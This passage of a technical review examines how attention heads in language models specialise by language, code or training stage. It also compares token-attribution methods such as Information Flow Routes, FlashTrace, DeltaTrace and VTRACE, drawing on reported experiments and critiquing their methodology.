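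Ferrando and Voita also examined what some of these heads write into the residual stream. What a head can write depends on its value-output matrix $W_{OV}^h$. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into a sum of simpler pieces. For a normalised stream $x$, the result is

$$x\,W_{OV}^h = \sum_{i=1}^{r} (x\,u_i)\,\sigma_i\,v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece works in three steps:

1. The product $x\,u_i$ measures how far the input lies along an input direction $u_i$.
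2. The singular value $\sigma_i$ amplifies or weakens the result.
3. The head adds the output direction $v_i$ to the stream with that strength.

A head in Llama 2-7B passes everything through 128 numbers, so there are at most 128 such pieces. Vocabulary projection turns each output direction into a list of words, and here it needs only the model's weights and no input text. The table gives some of the ten highest-scoring tokens for two code heads and two non-English heads:

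| Head | Domain | Direction | Some of the top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 19, head 17 | Code | 4 | return, Returns, returned, 返 (Chinese for "return") |
| | | 6 | function, junit, cursor, API |
| Layer 17, head 25 | Code | 1 | userId, filename, className |
| | | 2 | iOS, Xcode, iPhone |
| | | 3 | Java, JVM, Servlet |
| Layer 23, head 6 | Non-English | 1 | short Cyrillic, Chinese and Japanese tokens |
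| | | 2 | immagini, tout, pour |
| Layer 13, head 17 | Non-English | 2 | Indones, Malays, Philipp, £ |
| | | 3 | Queensland, Sydney, Australian |

The lists for the code heads are unlikely to be chance, particularly the one that has a Chinese character alongside several forms of "return". The head in layer 23 also fits its label. The head in layer 13 fits less clearly. Ferrando and Voita say that heads active on non-English text avoid English tokens, but "Queensland" and "Sydney" are English words for places in an English-speaking country. This head seems to have more to do with countries and regions than with languages. Yet the FLORES-200 sentences have the same content in every language, so their topics can't explain why the head is more active in Russian than in English.

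The lists also don't show whether a head promotes or suppresses the listed words. If $x\,u_i$ is negative, the head subtracts $v_i$ and makes those words less likely. The decomposition alone can't settle which happens, because reversing the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the matrix unchanged. To find out whether a head promotes "return", one would run the model on code and check the sign of $x\,u_i$ at the places where "return" comes next. Ferrando and Voita show between two and four directions per head and don't say how many of the others were readable.

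Information Flow Routes also did not switch off any of these heads. A direct test would remove head 17 in layer 19, measure how much worse the model gets at predicting code and web text, and compare this with removing other heads from the same layer. Without such a test, we know only that the heads write more in one domain than in another, and that some of what they can write suits the domain. Importance scores have been weak predictors of causal effect in other experiments, so the model could depend on these heads much less than their scores suggest.

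### Heads for a single language

In *Focusing on Language*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test for languages on Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. They attached a multiplier to each head and used the gradient to estimate how much the model's error would rise if the multiplier fell to zero. This takes one forward and one backward pass over text in each language. For each language, they selected the top 2% of heads, excluded those that mattered for all languages, and switched off the remaining heads in that selection.

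The table shows the effect on perplexity:

| Model and language | Full model | Random heads off | Language's own heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B, English | 8.18 | 8.26 | 9.57 |
| Aya-23-8B, Chinese | 8.66 | 8.94 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, English | 8.36 | 8.65 | 10.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Indonesian | 2.98 | 3.00 | 6.47 |
| Mistral-7B, English | 5.08 | 5.17 | 5.73 |
| Mistral-7B, Thai | 4.35 | 4.36 | 7.70 |

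For almost every language, removing its own heads hurt predictions the most. In all three models, English had the smallest proportional rise in error, perhaps because the models have more ways of processing the language most common in their training data.

These results show that single-language heads exist in some models, but they don't contradict the result for Llama 2-7B. The models are different, and Aya-23-8B had far more multilingual training. Liu and colleagues also measured an effect on the model's error, whereas the importance score measures the size of a contribution. Ferrando and Voita plotted domain heads only above an average importance of 0.015, so they could have missed a weak head for Italian. Running both methods on the same model would show which of these differences matters.

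Liu and colleagues also confirmed that some heads matter in every language. Switching off about 1% of Aya-23-8B's heads lowered its average score for summarising news articles from 78.5 to 66.2, while switching off random heads lowered it only to 77.7. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for retrieval heads, which copy relevant words from earlier in the text. Removing 50 of them lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on maths problems in four languages from 60.7% to 13.1%. Removing 50 random heads also caused a large drop, to 42.0%.

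*Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (Naufil, 2026), a much smaller study, switched off heads one at a time in 12 layers of Aya-23-8B and reported that some affected only English or only Hindi. With 384 heads tested on 500 questions per language, several such differences could easily arise by chance.

### The same task in English and Chinese

Using both information flow routes and path patching, Zhang and colleagues found that BLOOM-560M uses largely the same heads to identify indirect objects in English and Chinese. They also patched two monolingual models with the same architecture, GPT-2 Small and the Chinese model CPM-distilled. The Chinese model handled the names in the same three stages as GPT-2, with small differences. For example, GPT-2 had negative name movers, while CPM had a head that suppressed the repeated name by a different path.

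The two languages differ more in the past tense, which English marks on the verb and Chinese does not. Zhang and colleagues put 62 verbs into sentences like "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" and ran the sentences through Qwen2-0.5B. Many heads in the early layers were active in both languages. In layers 19 and 20, almost no head was often active in Chinese, but head 4 of layer 19 was often active in English. This head and its neighbour are the two past-tense heads found earlier by patching.

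Unlike the heads in Llama 2-7B, these heads were then tested causally, and the result partly supports the routes. Removing the two heads raised present-tense verbs by an average of 83 places in the English ranking, but raised the correct verb in Chinese by fewer than 5 places. The heads therefore suppress the present tense in English and have little effect in Chinese, although the model could still do the English task without them.

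The late feed-forward blocks mattered more. Removing those from layer 20 upwards reduced the share of English sentences for which the correct verb was the model's top choice from 58% to 18%. The model preferred the past tense to the present about half of the time, down from 97%. In Chinese, the share of correct top choices fell from about 26% to 24%, a difference of one verb. The model was already poor at the Chinese version, but removing a component that it needed for both languages should still have had a larger effect.

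The two heads also promote Chinese verbs with 了, a particle that marks a completed action, even when the prompt is in Chinese, so it would be misleading to call them English components. They seem to be past-tense heads that are used more often for English. The non-English and arithmetic heads in Llama 2 could also perform more general operations that those domains use heavily.

The routes were useful here because no matching altered prompts exist for the Chinese past tense. But the circuits they produce are larger and more generic, as Zhang and colleagues noted, so the routes are less useful for isolating the parts that a task requires.

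### How specialisation develops during training

Finding out whether a model's heads started out specialised requires examining it during training. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, therefore traced routes in OLMo-7B, whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. They used 40 snapshots, taken every 5,000 steps up to step 200,000, and the final model. The model had read 838 billion tokens by step 200,000 and 2.7 trillion by the end of training.

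The prompts covered 160 facts of ten kinds, such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". At every token of every sentence, the researchers recorded which heads and feed-forward blocks were in the routes. They then gave each head a role if it appeared in more than 10% of the relevant cases:

| Role | Relevant cases | Heads early in training | Heads at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | All tokens except the final period | 94 | 233 |
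| Entity | Subjects and answers, such as "Canada" and "Ottawa" | 0 | 13 |
| Relation-answer | Answers to one kind of question, such as all capitals | 8 | 78 |
| Answer-specific | The answer to one question, such as "Ottawa" | 11 | 99 |
| Total active | | 113 | 423 |

The entity figures can be calculated from the totals and the other three rows. A head that qualifies for several roles counts only under the broadest one. Active heads rose from 11% to 41% of the model's 1,024 heads, while general heads fell from 83% to 55% of the active ones. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that the model first relies on general-purpose heads and later adds specialised ones.

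General heads were fairly stable, while answer-specific heads changed the most. Heads often went from inactive to answer-specific and back. Most switching took place in the early and late layers, and layers 10 to 18 were comparatively steady. Only a fifth of the heads that were answer-specific in either the last snapshot or the final model had this role in both. But more than two thirds of training took place between those two points, so the low overlap doesn't show that roles change over short periods.

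The definition of the role also makes turnover more likely. If an answer is one token long, a head is either in its routes or not, so the 10% cut-off has no effect. A single sub-edge scoring just above the importance threshold is enough to make a head answer-specific for that fact, and a tiny drop in that score can remove the label.

For feed-forward blocks, Hakimi and colleagues raised the cut-off from 10% to 90%. All 32 blocks were active throughout. Most had a general role, and those from the middle layers onwards rarely changed roles. Some moved to relation-answer roles after about 35,000 to 40,000 steps, around the time accuracy passed 80%. The researchers suggest that the blocks may provide a stable base while the attention heads adapt.

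They caution that the high cut-off may exaggerate how general the blocks are, and that any large unit tends to look general because it contains many smaller parts. The scoring makes the second problem worse, because blocks pass a low threshold almost everywhere, while heads are often close to the threshold. Blocks would therefore look more stable than heads even if both changed equally during training.

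### Could the threshold produce the rise?

A fixed threshold could account for part of the growth in active heads. Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and the average importance of a head's strongest sub-edge rises from 0.006 early in training to 0.012 later, with some variation between tokens. At first the head hardly ever enters the routes. As its scores rise, it appears at a few answers and counts as answer-specific. Later it appears at most tokens and counts as general. If every head's scores doubled this way, the number of active heads would rise sharply, even though no head had specialised relative to the others.

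Such a drift would also turn specialised heads into general ones. Hakimi and colleagues found that specialised heads did tend to move to more general roles, while new specialised heads appeared faster than the old ones left. This pattern is also compatible with real specialisation, so we can't use it to choose between the two explanations.

More focused attention could have a similar effect, since a head passes the threshold more easily when it reads from a single position. A head that came to read from one token instead of ten could enter the routes without contributing any more in total. The way the head works would have changed, but it was already contributing before it entered the routes.

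Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed 10% cut-off may introduce bias. They found the same overall trends when they varied it within a reasonable range, so the result doesn't depend on one particular value. But a general rise in scores would raise the count at any cut-off. A better check would be to rank the heads at each snapshot, or to report each head's share of the total attention importance. If specialisation is real, heads should change places in the ranking and not just rise together.

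The choice of facts may also contribute. The researchers selected facts that the final model answered correctly with a probability above 75%, so the routes from early in training often lead to wrong answers. This matters mainly at the start of training, since accuracy reached 80% after 25,000 steps for facts about places and 70,000 for facts about names, while the number of active heads continued to rise.

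The study has no causal check, because patching a model of this size at 40 snapshots would have taken too much computation. Testing only the first and last snapshots would have taken much less and would have addressed the main question. Hakimi and colleagues also could not repeat the analysis on Pythia, another family of models with public snapshots. Pythia's attention and feed-forward blocks work in parallel, so tracing its routes would first require a different graph.

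Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, offer a partial comparison. They tracked a smaller related model, OLMo-2-1B, through training, using a gradient-based form of patching that always selects the top 10% of components, so a general rise in scores can't enlarge the circuit. For each example, they measured the share of the circuit made up of components that appeared in the circuits of at least 95% of examples of the same task. This share was highest within the first 32 billion training tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task, and then declined, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. This fits the idea that a model uses the same components for almost everything early in training and later varies them with the input. It can't confirm that the number of active heads grows, because the method fixes that number in advance.

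### How specific are circuits to their tasks?

Li and Subramani's main experiment tests specificity directly, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each task, they selected the top 10% of components for each of 1,000 examples and kept those that appeared in at least half of the examples. They then removed one task's circuit at a time and measured accuracy on all tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap is

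$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

A gap of zero means that a task suffers no more from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's. The researchers found circuits with two gradient methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and also repeated the experiment with individual feed-forward neurons:

| Parts of the circuit | Average gap, EAP-IG | Average gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and feed-forward blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
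| Individual neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

At the level of heads and blocks, the circuits were hardly specific. Replacing the removed activations with averages instead of zeros gave similar results. The neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred across examples, and only about 4% of a typical example's circuit belonged to the shared set. A smaller test with sparse autoencoder features, which are meant to represent single concepts, showed a similar trade-off between specificity and recurrence.

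This is a reason not to read too much into a list of important components, but it doesn't show that Llama 2's code or arithmetic heads are unspecialised. The low gap is largely due to feed-forward blocks. In the two Gemma models, EAP-IG circuits consisted almost entirely of feed-forward blocks and included most of the 26 in each model. Removing them would ruin performance on nearly any task. Ferrando and Voita's claim is about individual heads, most of which would not be in these circuits.

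Addition was an exception, and it is also the domain with the clearest result in Llama 2. When Li and Subramani removed the components that were in addition's circuit but not in another task's, addition lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25% on average. For each of the other five tasks, removing its unique components either hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself or did the task little damage. The addition components can include feed-forward blocks, so this is only indirect evidence that some heads specialise in addition.

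In Llama-3.2-3B, only 14 feed-forward blocks and three attention heads belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. One of these heads, head 18 of layer 15, seems to pick out whatever words the task depends on. At the end of the prompt, it gave 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems, 47% to the true and false values in logic problems and 47% to the names in indirect-object sentences. Someone who studied only arithmetic might think it was specialised for digits.

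The choice of method can also matter more than the choice of task. On average, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of the components that appeared in either one. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared only 23%. Differences between lists of heads may therefore reflect how researchers measured importance as much as what the model was doing.

Even when a single method finds different components, they may perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same and changed only how common the words were. The task was to continue a sequence of unrelated words that had appeared earlier in the prompt. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, with words from four frequency ranges and a mixed control group, and repeated each search three times. The 75 circuits differed between ranges, and those for rare words were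 consistently larger.

When Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other ranges, the differences between circuits barely affected accuracy. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They call this phantom specialization. To check that their tests could detect real specialization, they trained small models to use two different rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. The tests detected differences in both the circuits and what they did.

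Part of the explanation doesn't apply to Llama 2's domain heads. ACDC removes connections one at a time, so small differences can determine which of several interchangeable connections it keeps, whereas an average importance score involves no such search. The circuits also combined all token positions, while the routes keep them separate. But code and web text differ greatly in word frequency, grammar and layout, so a head could score higher on code without doing anything that only code requires. Testing the code heads on web text, and the web-text heads on code, would distinguish between these possibilities.

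## Can the scores trace a long answer back to its input?

Current language models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Someone who asks such a model about a contract usually wants to know which words of the prompt the answer depended on, rather than see a list of attention heads. Scoring words by how much the answer depended on them is called token attribution. In 2026, several research groups used the importance scores for token attribution, as a building block or a baseline.

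### One score per input token

Every sub-edge into the answer position comes from a particular token. One can therefore add up the importances of all the sub-edges from that token, over every head $h$ and layer $l$:

$$w_j = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} e_{t,j}^{l,h}$$

Here $t$ is the position being explained and $j$ is the source token. Dividing each sum by the total over all source tokens turns the sums into shares.

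This calculation doesn't use the threshold, which would set most tokens' scores to zero, so they couldn't be ranked. A threshold would also discard small contributions that can add up across layers. For example, a token with an importance of 0.004 in each of 32 layers gets a total of 0.128, more than twice as much as a token with a single edge of 0.05. A threshold of τ = 0.01 would keep only the second token's edge.

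However, the sum covers only the last step of each route. If a previous-token head has copied "John" into the stream at "went", and a later head reads it from there, the contribution is counted under "went" rather than "John". This matters more when the model writes a long text before answering, because the answer can depend on the model's own earlier sentences.

### Reasoning that absorbs the credit

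Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, call this problem absorption. They gave Qwen3-8B a task that required following a chain of facts through a long text, and traced its answer with existing attribution methods. As the written reasoning got longer, the reasoning's share of the credit rose from about 80% to over 90%, while the share of relevant prompt tokens among the top-ranked 10% fell from 26% to below 10%. These figures come from a single example, so they are only an illustration.

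Crediting the reasoning is reasonable, since the model did read its answer from there. But a user who wants to check the answer against the contract needs to know where the reasoning came from.

Tracing every reasoning token back to the prompt separately takes a lot of computation. For a span of $M$ generated tokens and a context of $N$ tokens, it requires about $M \times N$ comparisons between vectors in every layer. Pan and colleagues developed FlashTrace to avoid making so many comparisons.

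### Scoring a whole span at once

FlashTrace takes four things from information flow routes and ALTI:

- the proximity formula, including the L1 distance and the cutoff at zero
- the division of each attention output into one vector per source token
- the treatment of attention weights and normalisation factors as constants
- the conversion of proximities into shares

It compares the sum of everything the source token contributed to the tokens in the span with the sum of those tokens' representations, whereas the original formula compares a source token's vector with the representation of one output token. It does not use the threshold or build a graph.

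This saves work because a head moves the same vector $v_j$ from a source token to every later position and changes only the attention weight:

$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{i,j}$$

If three answer tokens attend to a source with weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, the method multiplies the source's vector by their sum, 0.7, and makes one comparison instead of three. It still has to add up the attention weights for every pair of tokens, but adding single numbers takes less compute than comparing vectors with thousands of coordinates.

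Adding contributions to different output tokens has a drawback, because they can cancel. Suppose the representations of two output tokens are (4, 1) and (−4, 1), and a source contributes (2, 0) to the first and (−2, 0) to the second. The source has a proximity of 2 for each token when the tokens are scored separately. If the contributions are added first, they sum to (0, 0) and the proximity is zero.

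Pan and colleagues estimated the loss by comparing FlashTrace with a version that traces every reasoning token separately. On a question-answering task, FlashTrace took 0.72 seconds instead of 11.2, and its two main error measures were 10% and 6% worse. So cancellation does not seem to ruin the scores, at least on that task.

### Tracing the reasoning back to the prompt

FlashTrace first scores the final answer against everything before it. It then makes the reasoning the new target, weighting each reasoning token by the credit it received in the first pass. Here is an invented example with two facts in the prompt:

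| Source | First pass, from the answer | Second pass, from the reasoning | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.29 |
| Fact B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.17 |
| Reasoning | 0.90 | 0.60 | |

The second pass has a weight of 0.90 because the reasoning received that share of the credit in the first pass. Fact A now ranks above fact B, since the model used fact A mainly while reasoning. The reasoning still holds 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54 of the credit, which further passes could trace back. Pan and colleagues used one extra pass in their main experiments.

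### Deletion and insertion tests

To test a ranking of prompt tokens, researchers keep the model's response fixed and change the prompt. In a deletion test, they mask the highest-ranked 5% of the tokens, measure the probability of the response, mask the next 5%, and so on. If the ranking is good, the probability falls early. An insertion test starts with every token masked and restores them in the same order, so a good ranking makes the probability rise early.

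RISE is the area under the resulting curve, with lower values better for deletion and higher values better for insertion. It depends only on how the scores rank the tokens. A second measure, MAS, also penalises scores of the wrong size. For instance, if the top 5% of tokens receive half of the total score, masking them should remove about half of the response's normalised probability.

Some tasks also have known evidence because researchers inserted the relevant sentences into the text. For these tasks, recovery is the share of evidence tokens that rank in the top 10%.

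### FlashTrace against the routes

Pan and colleagues tested FlashTrace on Qwen3-8B, mostly with 100 correctly answered examples per task. As a baseline, they computed scores from information flow routes for each answer token and averaged them. In the number tasks, the model had to find numbers hidden in unrelated essays. In the variable tasks, it had to follow assignments such as X2 = X1 through several steps. HotpotQA and MoreHopQA require combining facts from different paragraphs, and MATH contains competition problems.

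| Task | Recovery: routes | Recovery: FlashTrace | RISE deletion: routes | RISE deletion: FlashTrace | MAS deletion: routes | MAS deletion: FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two numbers | 47.1% | 48.3% | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.163 |
| Eight numbers | 1.2% | 7.5% | 0.371 | 0.352 | 0.460 | 0.427 |
| Variables, 4 steps | 25.3% | 75.5% | 0.102 | 0.110 | 0.148 | 0.166 |
| Variables, 10 steps | 15.5% | 51.4% | 0.153 | 0.143 | 0.201 | 0.198 |
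| HotpotQA | 26.8% | 38.4% | 0.074 | 0.033 | 0.166 | 0.128 |
| MATH | | | 0.354 | 0.348 | 0.490 | 0.446 |
| MoreHopQA | | | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.228 | 0.205 |

FlashTrace recovered far more evidence on the variable tasks, but the deletion results were much closer. The routes had the better MAS in six of the 11 tasks with known evidence.

The comparison also favours FlashTrace because the deletion test measures the probability of the reasoning and the answer together. The baseline explains only the answer tokens, while FlashTrace's second pass covers the reasoning as well.

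Recursive tracing, which is supposed to solve the absorption problem, made almost no difference on MoreHopQA. Adding the second pass changed RISE from 0.127 to 0.128 and MAS from 0.209 to 0.205, which doesn't support Pan and colleagues' claim of a significant improvement. Most of FlashTrace's advantage over the routes on this task must come from something else, perhaps from scoring the answer as a whole.

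The reported 130-fold speedup is for a 5,000-token response to a 100-token prompt. FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while the routes, the fastest baseline, took over 38 minutes. The gap should shrink for shorter responses because the baseline repeats its calculation for every generated token.

### Scores that can be negative

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reran these tests in *DELTATRACE* and cast doubt on FlashTrace's large lead in recovery. They ranked only the tokens in the passage, leaving out the question and instructions. With the same top-10% cutoff, the routes recovered 70.1% of the evidence on the four-step variable task and FlashTrace recovered 68.3%. Much of the routes' credit had probably gone to the question and instructions, which took up places in the original ranking.

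Liang and colleagues' own method, DeltaTrace, measures support and opposition separately. One of their examples combines a passage that mentions both William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton with a question about "the author of the play". A word can make the right name more or less likely, but proximity is never negative and is calculated without reference to the response.

DeltaTrace runs the model twice on the same response, once with the original prompt and once with the source words masked. It then divides the change in the response's log-probability among those words. When the change is large, ordinary gradients can't divide it exactly. For example, if an operation squares its input and the input rises from 1 to 3, the output rises by 8. The slope at 3 is 6, and multiplying it by the input's rise of 2 gives 12. DeltaTrace uses the average slope between the two points, 8 /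 2 = 4, which gives the correct rise of 8.

The same idea works for attention. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while the value it multiplies rises from 5 to 10. The output rises from 1 to 6. DeltaTrace assigns part of this change to the value and part to the weight, using the average of the other quantity each time:

$$\underbrace{0.4 \times 5}_{\text{value}} + \underbrace{7.5 \times 0.4}_{\text{attention weight}} = 2 + 3 = 5$$

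Information Flow Routes holds the attention weight fixed, so it cannot credit the words that changed that weight. DeltaTrace can trace the 3 points back to those words.

| Measure on Qwen3-8B | Routes | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence recovered, variable tasks | 79.4% | 76.6% | 87.8% |
| HotpotQA examples with all evidence found | 85.4% | 75.0% | 85.4% |
| RISE deletion, MATH | 0.354 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
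| RISE deletion, MoreHopQA | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.070 |
| RISE deletion, eight numbers | 0.371 | 0.352 | 0.429 |

DeltaTrace had a lower (better) RISE than the routes on 11 of 13 tasks. Part of this advantage may come from the deletion test, which masks words with an end-of-text token, because DeltaTrace explains the effect of that same masking. The recovery results don't have this problem, and DeltaTrace beat the routes on all ten number and variable tasks and tied with them on HotpotQA. For recovery, each method could select between 10% and 30% of the passage tokens, depending on the task.

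DeltaTrace needs a second run with altered input, which the routes were designed to avoid, and a backward pass. It still took about as long as FlashTrace on 16 examples, with a total of 11.4 seconds compared with 12.2.

### Images and indirect paths

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies token attribution to models that answer questions about images. These models split an image into patches and process each patch much like a word. In one example, the model correctly counted two dogs, but the ten tokens that the routes ranked highest included punctuation and the letters of the answer options and no image patches.

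Yuan and colleagues' method, VTRACE, first subtracts the average image vector from each patch's vector and the average text vector from each word's, so that what all patches or all words share doesn't count. It then measures how well each token's contribution aligns with the change that attention makes at a later token, and averages this over the layers. The result is a matrix $\widehat{W}$ of direct contributions between tokens. To include indirect ones, VTRACE adds up the paths of every length:

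$$R = \widehat{W} + \widehat{W}^2 + \widehat{W}^3 + \dots = (I - \widehat{W})^{-1} - I$$

The entry of $\widehat{W}^2$ for two tokens covers all paths through one intermediate token, $\widehat{W}^3$ covers those through two, and so on. The sum of these powers is finite because every step must go forward in the text. Finally, VTRACE masks the image, the text and then both, and uses the effects to set the image's total share of the credit.

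Averaged over six benchmarks with Qwen3-VL-8B, the RISE scores were:

| Method | Insertion, image and text | Deletion, image and text | Insertion, image only | Deletion, image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes | 0.536 | 0.249 | 0.577 | 0.389 |
| FlashTrace | 0.573 | 0.224 | 0.585 | 0.382 |
| VTRACE | 0.614 | 0.182 | 0.636 | 0.338 |

This comparison between the routes and FlashTrace is fairer than the original because all the methods explained the complete response. FlashTrace still did better, but only by a small margin when only image patches were ranked.

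Adding up the paths mattered most. Without it, VTRACE's insertion score for image and text fell from 0.610 to 0.470 in a separate test. In one example, a police officer's cap was essential to the answer, but the patch showing it ranked 164th of 176 by direct contribution. It ranked 51st by its strongest path and 2nd when all paths were added. Adding up paths also improved the routes' scores when Yuan and colleagues tried it.

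### What path sums can hide

Jin and colleagues give a reason to be careful with such sums. In their tests, attention rollout favoured early words, and attention flow, another method that combines many paths, favoured them even more. For the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tested words in exactly the order they appeared in 383 of 384 prompts.

Their alternative, RIFT, scores a word by its single best path. It treats the model as an electrical network in which a weak connection has a high resistance. Moving between two positions in a layer has a resistance of 2 divided by the attention weight, averaged over heads. Staying at the same position has a resistance between 1 and 2. The best path is the one with the lowest total resistance through the layers.

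Suppose the answer position attends to one word with a weight of 0.2 in a single layer, and to another with a weight of 0.02 in each of ten layers. Both words receive the same total attention, but RIFT ranks the first much higher because the best jump from it has a resistance of 10, compared with 100 for the second.

Jin and colleagues tested this on 576 prompts by replacing 12 words in each and measuring how much the model's preference for its answer changed. They replaced each word twice, with different random words, and averaged the two effects. Across nine sets of prompts, RIFT's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.68 with these averages, while rollout, attention flow and distance from the answer never exceeded 0.37. The effect of a single replacement is noisy, and RIFT predicted it 77% to 96% as well as the effect of the other replacement did. Jin and colleagues roughly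 estimate that the highest attainable correlation with the averages is 0.86 to 0.91.

This seems to contradict VTRACE, where adding up paths helped. Adding up paths also moved credit towards earlier tokens, with 75% of a token's credit coming from more than 20 positions back, compared with 42% for direct contributions. The image comes before the question in VTRACE's prompts, so counting more paths could raise the image's share even if the model didn't use the image. But the gain remained when Yuan and colleagues ranked image patches and question words separately, so a general shift of credit from text to image can't explain the gain.

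The two studies also trace answers of different lengths. VTRACE traces long responses, in which a model may use the same fact at several points in its reasoning. Jin and colleagues used prompts of at most 307 tokens and single-token answers, so there was no written reasoning for the information to pass through. In 94% to 100% of their prompts, the best path from the word containing the answer made just one jump. A single path could be enough for such answers but still miss much of what supports a long argument.

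Jin and colleagues did not test information flow routes, but their results are encouraging for the idea of keeping a few strong edges, because one of the other scores they tried, the widest path, is closely related to the threshold τ. A path's strength is that of its weakest connection, and a word's widest-path score is the strength of its strongest path. In the general form of the routes algorithm, a word stays in the graph as long as at least one path from it has every edge above τ. The word therefore drops out when τ reaches its widest-path score, computed from importances instead of attention weights. In the toy graph for "Paris is in", "Paris" drops out at 0.15 and "is" at 0.09.

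On attention weights, the widest path correlated at 0.48 to 0.63 with the effects of replacing words, and it tied with RIFT in four of the nine sets. One could rank a prompt's words the same way using the routes' own scores, by raising τ and recording the value at which each word disappears. This would not require choosing a threshold or summing over paths, but nobody seems to have tested it.
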